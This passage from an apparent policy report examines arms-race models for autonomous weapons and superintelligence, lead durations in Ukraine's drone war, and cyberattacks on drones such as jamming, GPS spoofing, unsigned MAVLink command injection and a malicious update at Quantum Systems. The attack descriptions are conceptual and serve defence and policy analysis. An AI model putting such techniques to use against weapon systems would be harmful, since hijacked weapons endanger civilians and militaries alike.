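Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one numerical example with fairly low hostility, the result depends on the chance that the most capable version of a state's weapon causes a disaster each time the state fields it. If that chance is above about 20 percent, neither state fields a weapon while one is behind, and both field the cautious version if they draw level. If it is below about 17 percent, both field their most capable version at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would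 therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster.

Stafford and colleagues apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. At the time, major militaries had held back from making their weapons fully autonomous for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety might lead governments to believe the weapons are safe enough when they are not. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes delay sharing small improvements, or work on making less powerful versions safer so that states prefer those. They don't think safety research is generally harmful. When hostility is high, states may already be fielding their most powerful weapons, so making those safer reduces the danger.

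The advice to delay is hard to follow, because a researcher would have to know how close a foreign government is to changing its mind. The model also assumes that the race ends when one state gains a decisive advantage. Few autonomous weapons would provide one, and a state that is behind has less reason to take risks now if it expects to copy its rival's drone next year.

### When self-interest favours a halt

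*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that no disaster is worse than a bitter enemy's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and adopting a moratorium. They found that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest if the disaster is bad enough.

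A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, so W is the size of the winner's advantage. A disaster harms each state by C, which can be greater than 1. The chance of disaster is zero if the winner has paused to maximise safety and 15 percent if it has been racing. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

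P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chance of winning, and the improvement is larger when σ is small.

Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing gives two thresholds for C. Below the lower threshold, both states race. Above the upper one, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. For evenly matched states, the formulas give these values:

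| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, a disaster has to be about nine times as bad as a safe win is good before rivals would halt without trusting each other. More uncertainty makes a halt easier because a sprint is less certain to succeed.

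A large lead produces a different problem, which is another version of the capable laggard. If Δ is 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the leader wins about 95 percent of the time when both states behave alike, so it can pause regardless of what its rival does. But if the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 percent to 18 percent by racing. With W at 1, the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.9.

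The model supports a halt on superintelligence better than one on autonomous weapons. Losing a drone fleet to a shared flaw would be a military disaster, but the harm would seldom be several times greater than the benefit of victory. A hijacked weapon that started a nuclear war would do that much harm, but a 15 percent chance of this seems much too high an estimate for most weapons. The argument for a halt is strongest for autonomy close to nuclear forces, where Washington and Beijing have agreed to a non-binding pledge.

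Improving safety can also do harm here. If research cut the risk of racing from 15 percent to 5 percent without changing the speed advantage, the thresholds in the first row would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 6.8 and 32. Two states facing a C of 5 could have paused together before the improvement but would both race after it.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe that losing control would do great harm. They cite opinion polls, open letters from scientists, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. These are decent evidence of attitudes to AI in general but weak evidence of what defence ministries think, and the Pentagon's 2026 strategy is evidence against the claim.

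### When the damage spreads

In the drone game, a state that waits is not harmed if its rival's drones go wrong. In reality, a hijacked drone could attack anyone, and a war it started would involve both sides.

Suppose both states suffer the full damage of a disaster, and the danger is the same whether one or both of them field the weapons. If its rival fields them, a state gets −L − pC by waiting and −pC by fielding them too. Fielding is then the better response however terrible the disaster is, because waiting does nothing to prevent it. With V and L at 10 and pC at 12, both states were certain to wait in the original game, but with shared damage each waits only if it is at least 83 percent sure that the other will.

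In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance researcher David Tan describes a "cancellation effect", in which the harm from a disaster appears on both sides of a state's comparison between going ahead and holding back, and so drops out. Tan concludes that a bigger catastrophe does not deter a race and only widens the "suicide region", where states go ahead despite expecting to lose by it. The paper is mainly about highly capable AI but names autonomous weapons as a plausible further example.

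The conclusion depends on Tan's comparison between going first and going second, which leaves out the possibility that nobody goes. Tan defends the omission by saying the race is already under way. If restraint is still possible, the size of the disaster does matter. In the drone game with shared damage, raising pC from 12 to 50 reduces the trust each state needs to hold back from 83 percent to 20 percent.

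Other models of shared disasters also leave room for cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), rivals face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the shared cost. When the cost is greater, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. According to a blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

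The cancellation effect is also weaker for autonomous weapons than for superintelligence. If the first superintelligence escapes control, a second may hardly matter, but each drone fleet has its own flaws. Suppose each fleet adds its own pC and both states bear all of it. If its rival fields a fleet, a state gets −L − pC by waiting and −2pC by fielding one too. Fielding in response is then better only if L is greater than pC, as in the original game.

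Some of the damage may fall on people outside both countries. Suppose the true value of pC is 12, but half of that harm falls on civilians in neutral states and neither government counts it. Each government then counts only 6 and fields the weapons. Each ends up with a payoff of −6, and outsiders bear a further 12 in total. Tan proposes making whoever deploys first legally liable, which would give that government a reason to count the harm to outsiders, but it is unclear who could make a nuclear power pay.

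### Divided governments, wrong guesses and repeated choices

All of these models treat a state as one person with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, citing a ruling party that cares about the next election. Military procurement has the same problem. If pC is 12 for the country, but an official expects to have changed jobs before most failures come to light and so counts only a quarter of it, the official sees a cost of 3 and recommends fielding. Monthly reports on "deployment velocity" strengthen that incentive. The country can therefore race even when it would be better off waiting, and a treaty that makes sense for both countries may still fail because of incentives within one of them.

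The models also assume that each side knows the numbers and knows that the other side knows them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two states may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win a war. In the drone game, if the true pC is 12 but both governments believe it is 6, they both field and end up at −12, the worst result for two fielding states in any of the three examples.

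A mistake about the other side's beliefs can be just as harmful. When V is 5, L is 10 and pC is 6, both states would like to wait. But if one thinks its rival values being first at 10, it expects the rival to field the weapons and so fields its own. A government that boasts about a decisive advantage could cause this mistake even if it does not believe the boast.

Finally, most of the models allow only one decision, whereas states make fielding decisions repeatedly and can punish each other for cheating. Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma from the first example repeatedly, and each promises to wait unless the other fields, then to field in every later round. A state that cheats gains 4 in one round and then gets −6 in every later round. Cheating leaves it worse off than waiting if the chance of another round is always above 40 percent. Repetition can therefore sustain restraint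 even where a single decision would not. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result for AI, provided that careful development brings enough benefit in the meantime and the end of the race is probably far off.

But a rival can punish cheating only after noticing it. If that takes five rounds, the cheat collects 4 five times before the punishment starts, and the chance of another round must be above 83 percent to deter cheating. A rival would probably notice extra uncrewed fighters sooner than that, but not a changed software setting in small drones.

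## Whether being first brings a lasting advantage

In the drone game, a state that fields first gains V, so the case for speed is strongest when V is large. V depends on how long the lead lasts. If two drones are equally deadly, one that rivals can match in six months gives its owner a smaller advantage than one they need ten years to match. The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how long such leads last.

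### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that military competition in AI was not an arms race. He used a test from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, under which a competition counts as an arms race only if two or more rivals of roughly equal strength raise their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time and because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25.

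Spending on military AI was far below the level of an arms race. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better.

Recent budgets make the answer less clear. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Steckler 2026), puts US defence appropriations at roughly $1 trillion in 2026. They have grown about 6 percent a year since 2020, before inflation, which is unremarkable by Wallace's standard. But the request for fiscal 2027 is $1.5 trillion, and if Congress approves it, the 50 percent increase in one year would easily meet the American half of the test.

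Spending on autonomy is growing faster. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and systems in its 2026 budget, according to Rolling Stone's *Das Militär setzt verstärkt auf KI. Das gefährdet Zivilisten*. For 2027 it wants $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, four times as much, though the two figures may not cover the same things. That is still less than 4 percent of the whole 2027 request. The Chinese half of the test cannot be checked because Beijing keeps its spending on these weapons secret.

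Spending is also a poor measure of competition in cheap weapons. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Yet at $500 each, the 2025 drones would cost $2.25 billion, about 0.2 percent of the American defence budget.

Although the competition failed Wallace's test, Scharre still feared that militaries that believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He also pointed out that a slow bureaucracy can still rush. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational use, yet it went into production before its first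 test flight.

Scharre has since become more pessimistic, writing that the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons (Scharre, 2026).

### One cycle in Ukraine

Russian units began the war with radio-controlled first-person-view drones. Ukrainian soldiers quickly learned to jam them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and engineers found two ways around this.

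One way to avoid jamming was to replace the drone's radio link with a very thin glass fibre, many kilometres long, that unwinds behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands. An enemy cannot jam the fibre, and the drone is also harder to detect because it emits no radio signal.

Ukrainian developers showed a fibre-optic drone to their military in 2022, and nobody was interested. One reason was the price. A 10-kilometre spool cost about $3,000, nearly ten times as much as a standard drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Another reason, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler, was that senior people thought the drones looked too primitive.

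Russia was the first to field fiber-optic drones in numbers. The Association of Old Crows, a professional body for electronic warfare, dates this to spring 2024 and says Ukraine followed shortly after. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* mentions a Russian model spotted in August 2024. The new drones made it harder for Ukraine to defend its supply routes near the front, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025).

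Ukraine needed much longer to compete on equal terms. As late as August 2025, a Euromaidan Press headline read *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear*. The Atlantic Council later described a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone with a range of about 40 kilometres and judged that Ukraine now led in some respects. In 2026, a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

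The other way around jamming was to put a small computer on the drone so that, if the link fails, it keeps flying toward the target its pilot picked. By December 2023, investigators had found Nvidia computer modules for this purpose in Russia's Lancet drones. In Ukraine, a company called The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 each. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes are still imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, adding the module to a $500 drone cuts the cost per drone that reaches its target from about $3,300 to about $1,100.

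Both sides have looked for countermeasures. Against fibre drones, soldiers use infrared and sound detectors, barriers and, as a last resort, shotguns. A second drone can also cut the cable by flying across it, so most fibre drones now carry a backup radio. Against onboard guidance, soldiers use decoys, smoke and cloaks that hide their body heat.

| Technique | First known use | Rival's answer | How long the lead lasted |
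|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | Start of the war, 2022 | Jamming | Short, but no exact dates |
| Fibre-optic control | Russia, spring or August 2024 | Ukrainian fibre drones; detectors and barriers | Perhaps months until Ukraine's first use; a year or more until it caught up |
| Onboard target guidance | Russia, by December 2023 | Ukrainian guidance modules; decoys and smoke | Unclear, since it is uncertain who was first |

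None of these drones chooses its own target. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the software. That may be changing, as The Week's *A killer robot revolution* reports that a drone apparently guided entirely by AI killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in August 2026. So far, the war provides good evidence of how quickly rivals copy drones, but weaker evidence of how quickly they would copy full autonomy.

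### Being first and being quick

Ukraine had a working fibre-optic drone two years before Russia fielded one in numbers, but gained nothing from it. Russia gained from fielding first because, for a time, Ukraine's jammers were useless against its best drones. Russia got there first by buying an idea that Ukraine had turned down, and it also had a supply of Chinese fibre.

Ukraine recovered because it had learned to adapt. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks.

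Long-range drones have a similar history. Iran gained a lot from having the Shahed, a cheap attack drone it designed, but much less from having it first. Russia then built its own version in such quantities that it took the lead in long-range strikes in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *How drone warfare developed in Ukraine in 2025*. An American company with perhaps fifteen employees reverse-engineered the Shahed and won a contract in summer 2025, and less than a year later US forces were using its copy in combat against Iran. Iran's own Shaheds still did a great deal of damage in that war.

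These dates suggest how much of a lead security work would use up. An extra month of security testing uses up a twelfth of a one-year lead and a third of a three-month lead. A two-year review would outlast either lead. Michael Robbins, who heads an American drone industry association, complains that technology can become obsolete before the Pentagon finishes buying it (SC Media's *US autonomous systems policy struggles to keep pace with drones*). Ukraine's experience is therefore a strong argument against long reviews but only a weak one against short ones.

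A two-week approval can miss hidden flaws. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit does not worry about bad equipment: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is sensible when the failure is visible and only one cheap drone is lost. It does not help against a flaw shared by many drones that an enemy has found and is saving for later, because the drones work normally until the enemy exploits it.

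### What slows American drones

Political scientists have long argued that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the speed of adoption depends on both money and how much an organisation has to change. Jeffrey Ding calls the belief that inventors automatically win the "innovation fallacy". Kane and Chaudhry apply the same idea to the Pentagon, arguing that the outcome of competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first.

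Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorted the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups, drawing on his own service and on interviews with officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers.

| Bottleneck | Example | Is it a security review? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Target detectors that fit on small computers do about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | No |
| Cultural | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025 | No |
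| Bureaucratic | One office bought a drone and another bought its munition | Partly, since buying offices also handle cybersecurity requirements |
| Political | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | No |
| Industrial | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and minerals | No, though limits on Chinese parts are a security rule |
| Testing | A helicopter drone flew in 2013 and was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Partly, since testers should include people who play the attacker |
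| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI update in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat | No |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | No |

Only two of the eight bottlenecks include much security work, and none is purely a security review. This weakens the claim that security is what holds the United States back. It doesn't refute the claim, because Steckler does not measure how much delay each bottleneck causes, and testing alone can take years. The rule against Chinese parts may also matter more than any review. One manufacturer said the rule makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive."

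The Replicator programme shows several of these problems. In 2023 the Biden administration promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, but the programme had delivered only hundreds by then. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, and officials who worked on the programme blamed the way the Pentagon bought them. The Switchblade had also done badly in Ukraine, because its makers and buyers had not tested it well enough against jamming. More testing against an enemy's methods would have made fielding it early more useful.

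Since then the Pentagon has removed many barriers, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects. It has not explained why. In August the Army disbanded a 600-person drone battalion that was meant to apply lessons from the war in Ukraine, saying the unit needed to refocus on its core tasks. No one has reported that a security reviewer was involved in that decision.

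Steckler wants the Pentagon to take more risks in buying and experimenting, but to modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them. He would hire more people to test autonomous systems by attacking them before an enemy does.

### How leads leak

A rival can copy a model without seeing its code through distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers distillation a major reason Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. On Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots, the gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent, though the leaderboard does not measure how much of this came from copying. Elbaum concedes that a good model is not enough, since a military still has to test it and put it to use.

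Distillation requires access to the outputs of the model being copied. Anyone can query a commercial chatbot, but the recogniser inside a drone sends its outputs only to the drone's other systems, so a rival has to work from captured drones, which are easy to obtain in a war fought with millions of them.

A rival can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, and that a country that falls behind might also sabotage the leader. They are writing about AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, but the point about theft applies at least as well to weapons. A military that skips security to get ahead is more likely to lose its lead through theft.

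Allies also share what they learn. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now trade battlefield lessons and develop weapons together. Russian drones get about 80 percent of their critical electronics from China, by one estimate. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. Iran applies lessons from its designs' performance in Ukraine to weapons for the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Fibre-optic drones have spread even further. A rebel group in Mali was reportedly using them by August 2025, within about a year and a half of their arrival in Ukraine.

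Skill spreads more slowly than hardware, which helps protect a lead in piloted weapons. A new pilot needs about three months of training to be minimally effective, and Steckler quotes an analyst's published estimate that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Autonomy could remove this protection, because a rival can copy software that does the pilot's job much faster than it can train 50,000 people. Leads in autonomous weapons may therefore be shorter than leads in piloted ones.

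The most durable lead in this field is China's lead in drone components. Chinese factories supply both sides of the war in Ukraine, and Ukraine has tried for years to build drones without Chinese parts but still cannot do so completely. China's lead comes from its dominance of the civilian drone market, not from fielding a weapon first.

### When a short lead might be enough

A lead of a few months could still decide a war that lasts a few weeks. Steckler warns that once a major war begins, it may be too late to catch up. Even proven weapons take time to deliver and learn to use. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine in May 2023, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to use them well.

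A lead in autonomous weapons helps in a war only if the war starts while the lead lasts. Suppose a war will start at some point in the next ten years, with every date equally likely, and a state holds a lead for nine months of that period. The chance that the war starts during the lead is only 7.5 percent. An attacker can choose the date, so a brief lead is worth more to a state that plans to start a war than to one that hopes to deter one.

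A better argument for speed is that a military that is always nine months behind will be nine months behind on whatever day the war starts. This is true, and it is a good reason to shorten every step from design to fielding, but not to drop any of them. Steckler's own list of what has to happen before the first shot includes testing and training as well as building.

The war with Iran is a partial test of whether a lead in AI can be decisive. The United States used AI to help choose targets and struck more than 13,000 in 38 days. Steckler judges that this brought no strategic success. Iran kept hitting American bases with drones that cost about $35,000 each, while the missiles that shot them down cost $4 million or more. The test is only partial because software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, and wars fail for many reasons. Still, it is hard to imagine a much bigger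 lead in military AI than the one the United States had over Iran.

A lead might also grow over time. Scharre gives the best historical example in the same article in which he denies there is an arms race. Because Europe industrialised early, its share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre expects early adopters of AI to gain in a similar way, but mostly through their economies. Europe's lead came from decades of using machines widely, which is very different from fielding one weapon a few months early.

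AI that improves itself could make a lead grow much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better models might help build even better ones, but doubt that this would bring lasting dominance. A country might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and rapid progress also makes it more likely that nobody stays in control.

For drones, the advantage seems more likely to grow in an ordinary way. The side that fields them first records real combat, trains a better model on the recordings, and uses that model to collect better recordings. The enemy limits this advantage by changing its camouflage and tactics, which makes old recordings less useful.

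Manufacturing may matter more than either. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that cheaper and better uncrewed weapons may favour countries that can produce them in huge numbers. Factories take years to build, so a country that starts early could stay ahead for a long time. But it can build the factories while its engineers are still securing the weapons' software.

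## How autonomous weapons are attacked

CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warns in *UAS Cybersecurity* that each point where a drone connects to something else is a potential target. Attackers have already used several of these, including radio links, satellite navigation and software updates.

Most known cases involve piloted or reconnaissance drones, and none of those below involved a weapon choosing its own targets. Autonomous weapons use many of the same parts, so the cases are good evidence about those parts, but they provide little evidence of how often an attack on an autonomous weapon would succeed.

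### Jamming and eavesdropping

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone uses, so the drone cannot pick out its pilot's commands. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels, so if the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the noise arrives 100 times stronger than the commands. This favours the target's defender, because the drone has to fly toward the jammer and away from its pilot.

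Intercepting a drone's signals is harder to notice than jamming them. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had captured live video from American Predator drones with a $26 program that people normally bought to record satellite television. The drones sent the video unencrypted. American forces learned of the interception when they found recordings on a captured militant's laptop. The militants could see what the Americans were watching, but there was no sign that anyone had taken control of an aircraft.

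The Pentagon had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. Repairs were slow. In 2012, Wired reported that only 30 to 50 percent of Predators and the larger Reapers used fully encrypted transmissions.

An autonomous weapon can avoid both problems by switching its radio off, and this is the best security argument for autonomy. But the weapon then can't receive an order to stop. If the radio stays on to receive one, an enemy can jam it.

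### False positions

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint when they arrive, and a small transmitter on the ground can drown them out. In late 2022, drones that the German company Quantum Systems had supplied to Ukraine began crashing on their way home. Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę* explains that Russian forces were jamming the satellite signals, which caused the drones to get lost. Quantum responded by making the drones more autonomous, with AI software that acts as an extra pilot, and by adding a manual mode that lets a soldier land the drone with an Xbox controller.

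Spoofing is a more ambitious attack, in which counterfeit satellite signals make the receiver calculate the wrong position. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed a small civilian helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, with the owner's consent. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot flew it toward the ground until a safety pilot took over. Civilian satellite signals at the time carried no proof of their origin. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to fake.

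That difference is central to the dispute over the RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone that came down in Iran in December 2011 and was shown on Iranian television, apparently almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's control link, which made it fly on autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials blamed a malfunction. The Iranian account is possible in principle, but it requires the attackers to have defeated or bypassed the encrypted signals, and Iran had an obvious motive to claim credit for an accident. Nobody outside the two governments has been able to establish which account is true.

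Giving an autonomous weapon a false position could do more harm than making it crash. If an enemy shifts a drone's calculated position by three kilometres, the area in which it is allowed to attack shifts by the same distance, and the drone may strike vehicles that its orders were meant to protect. The safety pilot in New Mexico could see that the helicopter was diving, but a drone on its own would need some independent check of its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

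### Who is giving the orders

A drone must also check that commands come from its owner. Many civilian drones and some military ones use MAVLink, a widely used format for messages between a drone and its ground station. The current version lets the sender attach a signature, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce, but signatures are optional. A drone that doesn't require them will accept any well-formed command, whoever sends it.

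*Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks disclosed several MAVLink weaknesses and examined what happens after an attacker takes over one drone. The attacker can use that drone to reach the ground station and the other drones in the group, because they already trust it and exchange messages with it. The talk covered what is technically possible, not an attack in a war, but it bears directly on swarms because their drones have to accept messages from each other to work together. Signing messages would not stop the attack if the captured drone holds a valid key.

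Ordinary carelessness can be enough to let attackers into a drone system. China's Ministry of State Security says that intruders using overseas internet addresses got past the login of a platform that a large Chinese company used to manage inspection drones, and read its flight logs and equipment lists. According to the ministry's account in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, unpatched software and weak passwords are common on such platforms and can let an attacker issue flight commands. The ministry blames foreign spies, which it has reason to do whether or not it is true, but the technical faults it lists are believable. Zeniewski's *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* lists a similar fault, weak communications links, among the main dangers to military drones.

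### The false update at Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems had a more serious problem in late October 2026. By then investors valued the company at €7 billion. Earlier that month Chancellor Friedrich Merz had announced in Kyiv that Ukraine would receive thousands of interceptor drones, which Quantum planned to build there.

Intruders broke into the company's network and placed a malicious program on an internal server, according to a Der Spiegel report relayed by the Polish broadcaster RMF24. They disguised it as an update to QBase, the software soldiers use to plan flights of the Vector reconnaissance drone. The server then sent the false update to customers, including the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. It went to their servers rather than directly to their drones, and inspectors noticed it on the servers because nobody had scheduled an update. The Bundeswehr temporarily grounded all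 its drones from the company.

TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* reports that the malware might have allowed infected installations to receive unauthorised instructions. An attacker with access to planning software could presumably see the drones' planned routes and perhaps change them.

Quantum made the attack public on 12 November but gave much less detail than the newspapers did. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Drohnenhersteller Quantum Systems meldet Cyberangriff*, the company confirmed an active attack by hostile actors, said that it and the authorities had contained it, and assured users that they could operate the drones without risk. TechRadar writes that the company confirmed the attempt on its update system. But dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* reports that the company did not say what the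 attackers were after, and the detail about the update server came from the press.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Hostile actors attacked the company in late October | Quantum Systems |
| Prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating persons unknown | The prosecutors' spokesperson |
| The attackers spread a false QBase update | Der Spiegel; two people who spoke to the Financial Times |
| The update reached Bundeswehr servers | Der Spiegel |
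| The Bundeswehr stopped flying the drones for a time | Der Spiegel and the Financial Times; the defence ministry would not comment |
| The malicious code never reached an aircraft | Press reports; the company says only that flying is safe |
| Russia was responsible | Nobody, publicly |

The reports also differ on who noticed. Der Spiegel credits inspectors on the customers' side, while TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* says the alarm was raised inside the company and that the number of customers who installed the update is unknown. Babel's *У Німеччині хакери атакували компанію Quantum Systems, дрони якої використовують українські військові* cites Financial Times sources as saying that Quantum warned its customers about the file.

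In either version, a simple defence worked. Somebody knew which updates to expect and questioned one that was not on the list. The update also had to pass through a server on the ground before it could affect a flight, which gave people time to look at it. None of the published accounts mentions whether the file carried a valid digital signature. A signature shows that a file came from the company's own systems, so it offers little protection once an intruder controls those systems.

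In 2017 nobody stopped a similar attack in time. A fake update to Ukrainian accounting software infected computers in at least 65 countries, according to RMF24, and investigators held Russian military intelligence responsible. The victims had installed updates promptly, as security specialists usually recommend.

The check that saved the Bundeswehr would be harder to carry out in an army that changes its drone software every few weeks. An unexpected update stands out when updates are rare, but a fourth update looks normal to a unit that has already received three that month, each with the latest countermeasure to Russian jamming.

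The failed attack still grounded drones and caused Quantum to miss a military exercise. An enemy who wants to ground a fleet for a week may be able to do it with a convincing scare at the right moment, even without working malware. Germany could be cautious because it was at peace. According to the Financial Times, only the Bundeswehr had suspended flights, which suggests that Ukrainian units kept flying the same drones. The German fleet also began small. *Marktverfügbare Drohnen für die Bundeswehr* (2023), from the Bundeswehr's procurement office, BAAINBw, announced a first order of 14 Vector systems for army special forces. Grounding thousands of armed drones that an army had counted on would be a much harder decision.

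Another target like Quantum was CubePilot, an Australian company whose autopilots go into many manufacturers' drones. In July 2026 it took systems offline after what it called a security incident, according to Defence Connect's *CubePilot boss confirms defence systems taken offline after ‘security incident’*. TecnoAndroid describes the incident as DNS hijacking, in which attackers redirect people who look up a company's internet address. The attackers could have used this to send customers false updates, but nobody has confirmed that they did. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that Ukrainian authorities and drone makers have agreed to set up a permanent group to warn each other of such attacks.

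### The K3 Scout's cameras

A component can also arrive with an unwanted connection built in. In March 2026 the British navy announced that it would buy 20 uncrewed boats, the K3 Scout, from the British company Kraken for £12.3 million. The boats will go to the Coastal Forces Squadron and the Royal Marines' 47 Commando for training, development and operations (Royal Navy, *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations*, 2026). They can carry 600 kilograms, stay at sea for 30 days, and be used for strikes and surveillance.

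On 9 August The Telegraph reported that cameras on the Royal Navy's new drone boats had been sending data to an internet address in China. The cameras came from a third company and contained Chinese-made components. Newdick (2026), in *Chinese Components In Royal Navy’s New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*, separates what the Ministry of Defence admitted from what only The Telegraph claimed. The ministry confirmed that a routine cyber assessment had found "an issue" with a part of the boat, and said that the supplier had given assurances about the part's security. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed military data or systems, or sent military data out.

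The Telegraph's unnamed source went further, saying that the cameras sent "heartbeat" messages, which are short automatic signals that a device is on and working, to the Chinese address, and that the ministry then cut the cameras' internet connection. The two accounts are compatible if the ministry does not count a heartbeat as military data. A heartbeat can still be useful to an enemy because it may also carry the device's location, as Business Standard's *UK Navy finds Chinese parts in unmanned vessels, officials deny data breach* points out. Dee's *Royal Navy and QinetiQ preparing Kraken K3 Scout USV for deployment* reports that the navy was preparing the boats for possible use in the Strait of Hormuz, where a crewless boat that sent out its position would be easier to find.

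Nobody has shown that China planted the connection or used it. Cheap cameras often contact their manufacturer's servers for ordinary commercial reasons. Alicia Kearns, an opposition politician, said the cameras had recorded special forces' faces and training, but the ministry's findings don't support the idea that such pictures left the country.

The failure was relying on paperwork. Kraken said the cameras complied with the NDAA, the American defence law that excludes parts from restricted manufacturers, and that they had "a small number of components originating from outside the United Kingdom". But a part can satisfy a rule about who made it and still contact a foreign server. The assessors found the problem by examining what the equipment did.

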